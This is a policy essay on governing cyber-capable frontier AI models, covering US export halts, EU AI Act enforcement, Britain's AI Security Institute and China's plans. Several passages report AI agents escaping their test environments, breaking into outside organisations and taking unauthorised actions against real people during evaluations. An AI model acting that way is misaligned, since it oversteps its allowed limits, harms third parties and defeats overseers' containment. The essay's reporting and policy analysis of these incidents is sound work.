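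Delay also depends on the law's design. The FRONTIER Act requires no approval before release, so there would be no queue. Warner's proposal sets a fixed wait of 21 days. If open-weight models match a new closed model after about six months, that wait would use up roughly 12 per cent of the defenders' head start. A developer could avoid most of that loss by giving selected defenders the model during the wait, if the law allowed it.

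Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, told Axios that any pre-release check would face pressure to be quick because companies are eager to launch. She prefers regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company. These would not delay launches, and they would also cover unreleased models, which staff can misuse and spies can steal. They would not catch a jailbreak on the third day after release either, but assessors who already knew the model could judge the jailbreak faster.

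Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China already requires developers to pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public, and that more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025. This shows that compulsory review can coexist with a fast-moving industry. It is weaker evidence about cyber testing, because the Chinese review largely concerns political content.

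Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. The magazine Reason calls it strange that Amodei would give more power to an administration that had already used secret judgements against his company. The FRONTIER Act would leave the decision with the commerce secretary, the same official who stopped Fable 5. He would appoint a new under secretary for AI security, whom he would have to consult but could overrule. He could also choose the officer who ran the hearing.

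The bill would require the secretary to publish final orders and send every order to Congress within three days. These checks are useful but may come too late for a company he wants to punish. Until an order is final, courts could hear only claims that the law itself, or the secretary's position under it, is unconstitutional. A developer might have to wait weeks before a judge could hear its claim that he was retaliating against its public criticism, the argument on which Anthropic won in California. Congress could fix this by letting courts hear such claims at once.

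A future secretary might also avoid the bill's limits. The bill would be the only lawful route for stopping a model over imminent catastrophic risk, but a secretary could give a different reason and use export controls, as Lutnick did when his letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. The developer would then have to persuade a court that the stated reason was a pretext. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (2026) finds that courts have begun to probe such reasons in cases like the orders halting offshore wind farms, but that little of the law is settled.

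In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay of 10 November 2026, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Applied to hacking, resilience would mean spending on faster repairs, backups, replacement of old equipment and staff for local utilities.

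The evidence on open-weight models supports the case for repairing vulnerable systems. A law can delay a dangerous ability by some months, but hospitals will then have to withstand it anyway. Repairs also protect against foreign models, stolen weights and human hackers, and officials can't use them to punish a company they dislike. But replacing the controls in a water plant can take years, and the plant remains exposed until the work is done. A power to halt a model temporarily, subject to review, would be most valuable during those years, provided that the people doing the repairs kept access to the model.

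## What other governments can do about models built abroad

The United States can halt an American model because its courts have jurisdiction over the developer's staff and computers. Other governments don't have this power over Anthropic or OpenAI. Criminals may use a model against hospitals in these countries before the governments' own experts have tested it. The developer may refuse to give these governments the model for defence, and the US government may cut off access that the developer has already granted.

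### Allied requests for Mythos

Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic at first gave no organisation elsewhere in Europe early access, according to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*. Other allied officials soon asked for access. The governor of the Bank of England pressed for it to protect banks, and the head of Germany's federal cyber security office was in "active dialogue" with the company, according to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations.

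The Next Web reported that the European Commission, the EU's executive, held four or five meetings with Anthropic and sent officials to San Francisco to press its case. In May Anthropic declined an invitation to a European Parliament hearing, citing short notice. OpenAI gave the Commission access to its new model that month, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Around the start of June, Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Anthropic had reason to be careful, because a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it launched, The Next Web reported. The June export order then interrupted the talks.

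The EU asked for access to Mythos, and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. ENISA got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Anthropic limited ENISA to defensive use and did not give it the newer Mythos 5.1.

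A test by ENISA also does little to help a hospital in Lyon that needs its own software checked. Anthropic has let some foreign organisations, including NATO, into Project Glasswing. The Commission and ENISA are writing a "blueprint" to help other European bodies get access to such models, but the blueprint cannot force a developer to give anyone access.

### Two readings of the June shutdown

After the loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, French politicians on both the right and the left warned about dependence on the United States. Jordan Bardella, on the nationalist right, treated the loss as a question of sovereignty and urged support for the French developer Mistral. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the order a "kill switch", meaning that Washington could turn off digital services across Europe at will.

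In a commentary for CEPA, Elly Rostoum argues that governments put themselves at Washington's mercy when they build their operations on American frontier models, even if the United States is not hostile to them. The United States has shown that it can unilaterally withdraw access worldwide, and allies have no real way to appeal.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, collects the French reactions and rejects the idea of an off switch aimed at Europe. He starts from reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, they needed a power they could use at once. Neither emergency sanctions nor the Defense Production Act suited a recall, which left export control, and it separates people by nationality because it is a law about foreigners. Americans lost the models too, which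 Christakis calls "a strange way to single out Europe".

He also points out the irony that Europe has long urged governments to restrict powerful models with unreliable safeguards, and that its own authorities would have been under pressure to act on a similar warning. He still criticises the procedure, because the United States gave its allies no notice and its order, which was based on nationality, blocked a French engineer protecting a power grid but not an American criminal.

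Christakis's argument is persuasive about what happened on 12 June but less persuasive about what came after. In his letter, Lutnick gave diversion to foreign military intelligence as the reason, so the distinction between Americans and foreigners was part of the stated purpose as well as a product of the statute. When he eased the order, he restored Mythos 5 to American institutions first. Officials may simply have found those institutions quicker to vet, but allied defenders still had to wait longer.

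Dependence can be a reason to worry even without a hostile motive, because a hospital that loses a tool is equally exposed whatever the reason. Europe's loss was limited, however, because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available throughout the 18 days.

Some Europeans concluded they would be better off without such models. Christakis thinks this is bad advice for now, since it would leave flaws in European networks for attackers to find. Building a European alternative makes more sense but is slow. BNP Paribas and Mistral began work on one during the dispute over access. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, wants European base models so that the EU depends on neither America nor China, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

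In the meantime, a European organisation can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no foreign government can switch it off. On 7 July, the European Commission made a similar recommendation in *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which told organisations to start using AI that was already available, including open-source models, to find and fix flaws. Such models would miss some of the flaws that Mythos finds.

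### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission has more power over American developers than the long wait for Mythos suggests. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
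|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state its purpose and a deadline |
| Article 92 | Demand access to a model and evaluate it | The access is for checking compliance and risk, not for repairing European software |
| Article 93 | Request compliance, safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | A request for safeguards needs an evaluation that found a serious risk |
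| Article 101 | Fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company must first have a chance to respond |

The 3 per cent ceiling applies to any company with more than €500 million in turnover, since 3 per cent of €500 million is €15 million. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million.

Lawyers disagree about how strong these powers are. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models and that fines are the most it can impose. His first claim is contradicted by *Article 93* of the EU AI Act (European Commission), which lets the Commission request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reads this as a power to require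 those steps. But Scannell is right that the Commission relies on fines to enforce such a request, and that a restriction may achieve little if people can still reach the model over the internet.

Under the Act, developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks before selling them in Europe, but they do not need a licence or the Commission's approval. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, describes technical talks with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". If a company offers during these talks to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that promise binding by a formal decision. EU courts can review the Commission's decisions. Anthropic made comparable promises to Lutnick in June, but no published procedure governed them.

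The Commission's most drastic power under the Act, having a model withdrawn from the European market, has the same drawback as the American export order. Defenders in Europe would lose the model, while an attacker in another country could keep using it against European targets. The power is therefore most useful as a threat to get developers to improve their safeguards.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe, and Fortune (2026) reported plans for 38 more. The Commission does not expect a new EU capacity for evaluating models, including their cyber abilities, to start operating until 2027.

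### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns the AI agents that left their test environments in the summer and broke into other organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express). By 26 August the Commission had sent its first formal requests under the Act to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen later said that about ten of the requests concerned security and about 20 copyright and training data, and that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

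OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In October, the AI Office asked both companies specifically about the incidents. A panel of independent scientists helped write the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every time a model had breached containment, say whether the breach had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since.

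The European Commission received OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its requests for information on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. As of 6 December it had not done so. Its spokesman said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

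By then, nearly five months had passed since Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers. The American export order took effect within hours, and Anthropic never saw all the evidence behind it. The European procedure gives a company much more opportunity to respond, but it could not have contained an attack in progress.

### Whether the law covers a model still in testing

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. Several lawyers think the Commission therefore has no authority over the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents, for example, included unreleased models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Commission has authority.

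Officials have offered three answers. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which he said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

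The answer based on risk assessment seems the most promising, because Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The argument about escape is weaker because, although the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned these attacks. Treating internal use as a sale would stretch the ordinary meaning of a market and could leave little of the exemption.

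The Commission would have an easier case against a company that was testing a model it already sold in Europe, because the exemption covers only work before release. A victim inside the EU would also help the case. MLex reported in September that OpenAI's models had targeted a German website.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to settle the question in general instead of case by case. He argues that the danger begins when the technology exists, not when a company offers it to the public, and that the Act needs amending if the exemption covers escapes. The summer's incidents support his point about the danger, because they harmed other organisations before any customer had used some of the models involved.

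A case against either company would also strain the EU's relations with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. The Commission still depends on some of those firms for early access to their models.

### What EU cyber law requires of operators and software makers

The EU's powers over its own hospitals, banks and software suppliers apply wherever an attacker's model was built, even if it is an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

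The NIS2 Directive covers operators in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. They must manage their cyber risks, which includes handling vulnerabilities, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident. Member states can fine the most important operators, with a maximum of at least €10 million or 2 per cent of turnover. But the directive itself sets no fixed deadline for installing a fix, unlike CISA's three-day rule for American federal agencies.

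Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027 they must also design products securely and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. This should reduce the number of products abandoned by their makers, one of the weaknesses listed in the Five Eyes statement. Volunteers who write free software without selling it are largely exempt. The exemption spares them paperwork they could not manage, but it means that repairs to many shared libraries remain voluntary.

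Banks are subject to a stricter law, DORA, which also lets financial supervisors inspect the cloud companies that many banks rely on. The Cyber Solidarity Act funds a reserve of private security firms that can help after a large attack. That reserve would have been useful in October, when security firms were turning victims away, if it had enough staff to handle many emergencies at once.

### Britain's access without a licensing law

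Britain cannot force foreign developers to hand over models before release, but its AI Security Institute has tested more of these models than ENISA has. This arrangement began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where leading companies agreed to let governments test their models. The institute now receives advanced models under voluntary agreements with the big developers, according to a Reuters article on Euronext.

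In return, developers get help from the institute's specialists, who look for ways round a model's safeguards. The institute also works with the NCSC, which knows how state hackers operate. Its testers made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before the launch, and a company would much rather learn of such a weakness from them than from a criminal. ENISA probably had less to offer in the spring, since in July the Commission was still only planning a secure platform on which the agency could test AI for cybersecurity.

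Britain's position depends on the developers' continued goodwill. An insider told Techzine that AISI, like ENISA, did not receive Mythos 5.1, although it did test Mythos 5.2 before that model's release in November. The unpublished American framework may also limit what companies share.

Early access also makes a government responsible for containing the models it tests. In August AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during one of its exercises, some of them against real people and organisations. AISI found 19 such actions in ten of the exercise's 122 runs. Agents running on Mythos 5 took 17 of them. ENISA, which is new to this work, faces the same risk.

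The NCSC cannot order a company to fix anything. Sector regulators have that power under rules from 2018, which cover services such as energy, water and health. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend the rules to data centres and to firms that manage other companies' computers. Operators would have to notify their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of a serious incident and send a full report within 72 hours. The bill would allow fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for serious breaches. Ministers could also direct a regulated organisation to take particular steps when national security required it.

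That last power could shorten the patch gap. If an AI system found a dangerous flaw in equipment used by every British water company, a minister could order the companies to disconnect or repair the equipment. But the bill regulates operators and their suppliers, so it would not let a minister stop a model's release, and it would not guarantee AISI an early copy.

### China's plans and its open-weight models

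China's leaders have begun to describe frontier AI as a danger in its own right. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that a runaway increase in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

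The essay is evidence that such fears have become acceptable among the party's leaders. It creates no legal duty, and any resulting law might address loss of control but leave hacking by people to existing rules.

The Chinese government also has an interest in the flaws that models find. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this had helped Chinese state hackers use more zero-days. If AI finds many more flaws in Chinese products, the ministry will learn of many more before the makers have fixed them. American companies have similar worries about sharing flaws with the NSA through Gold Eagle.

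For other countries, China matters most as the source of the best open-weight models. The AI Act applies to Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, and the AI Office has already sent some of them questions. The office could fine them or request a recall. A recall would stop a European cloud service from offering the model, but it would not remove the copies on criminals' computers. American export controls do not cover Chinese models.

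Only the Chinese government can easily stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model. It could require developers to test models for hacking ability before release and forbid them to publish the weights of the most dangerous ones. Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which shows that at least one Chinese developer accepts some restraint, but its competitors do not have to do the same.

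Europeans should have mixed feelings about such a rule. It would deprive criminals of free models that are only about half a year behind the best closed ones, but it would also deprive European hospitals and banks of many of the strongest models they can run without permission from an American company or the US government.
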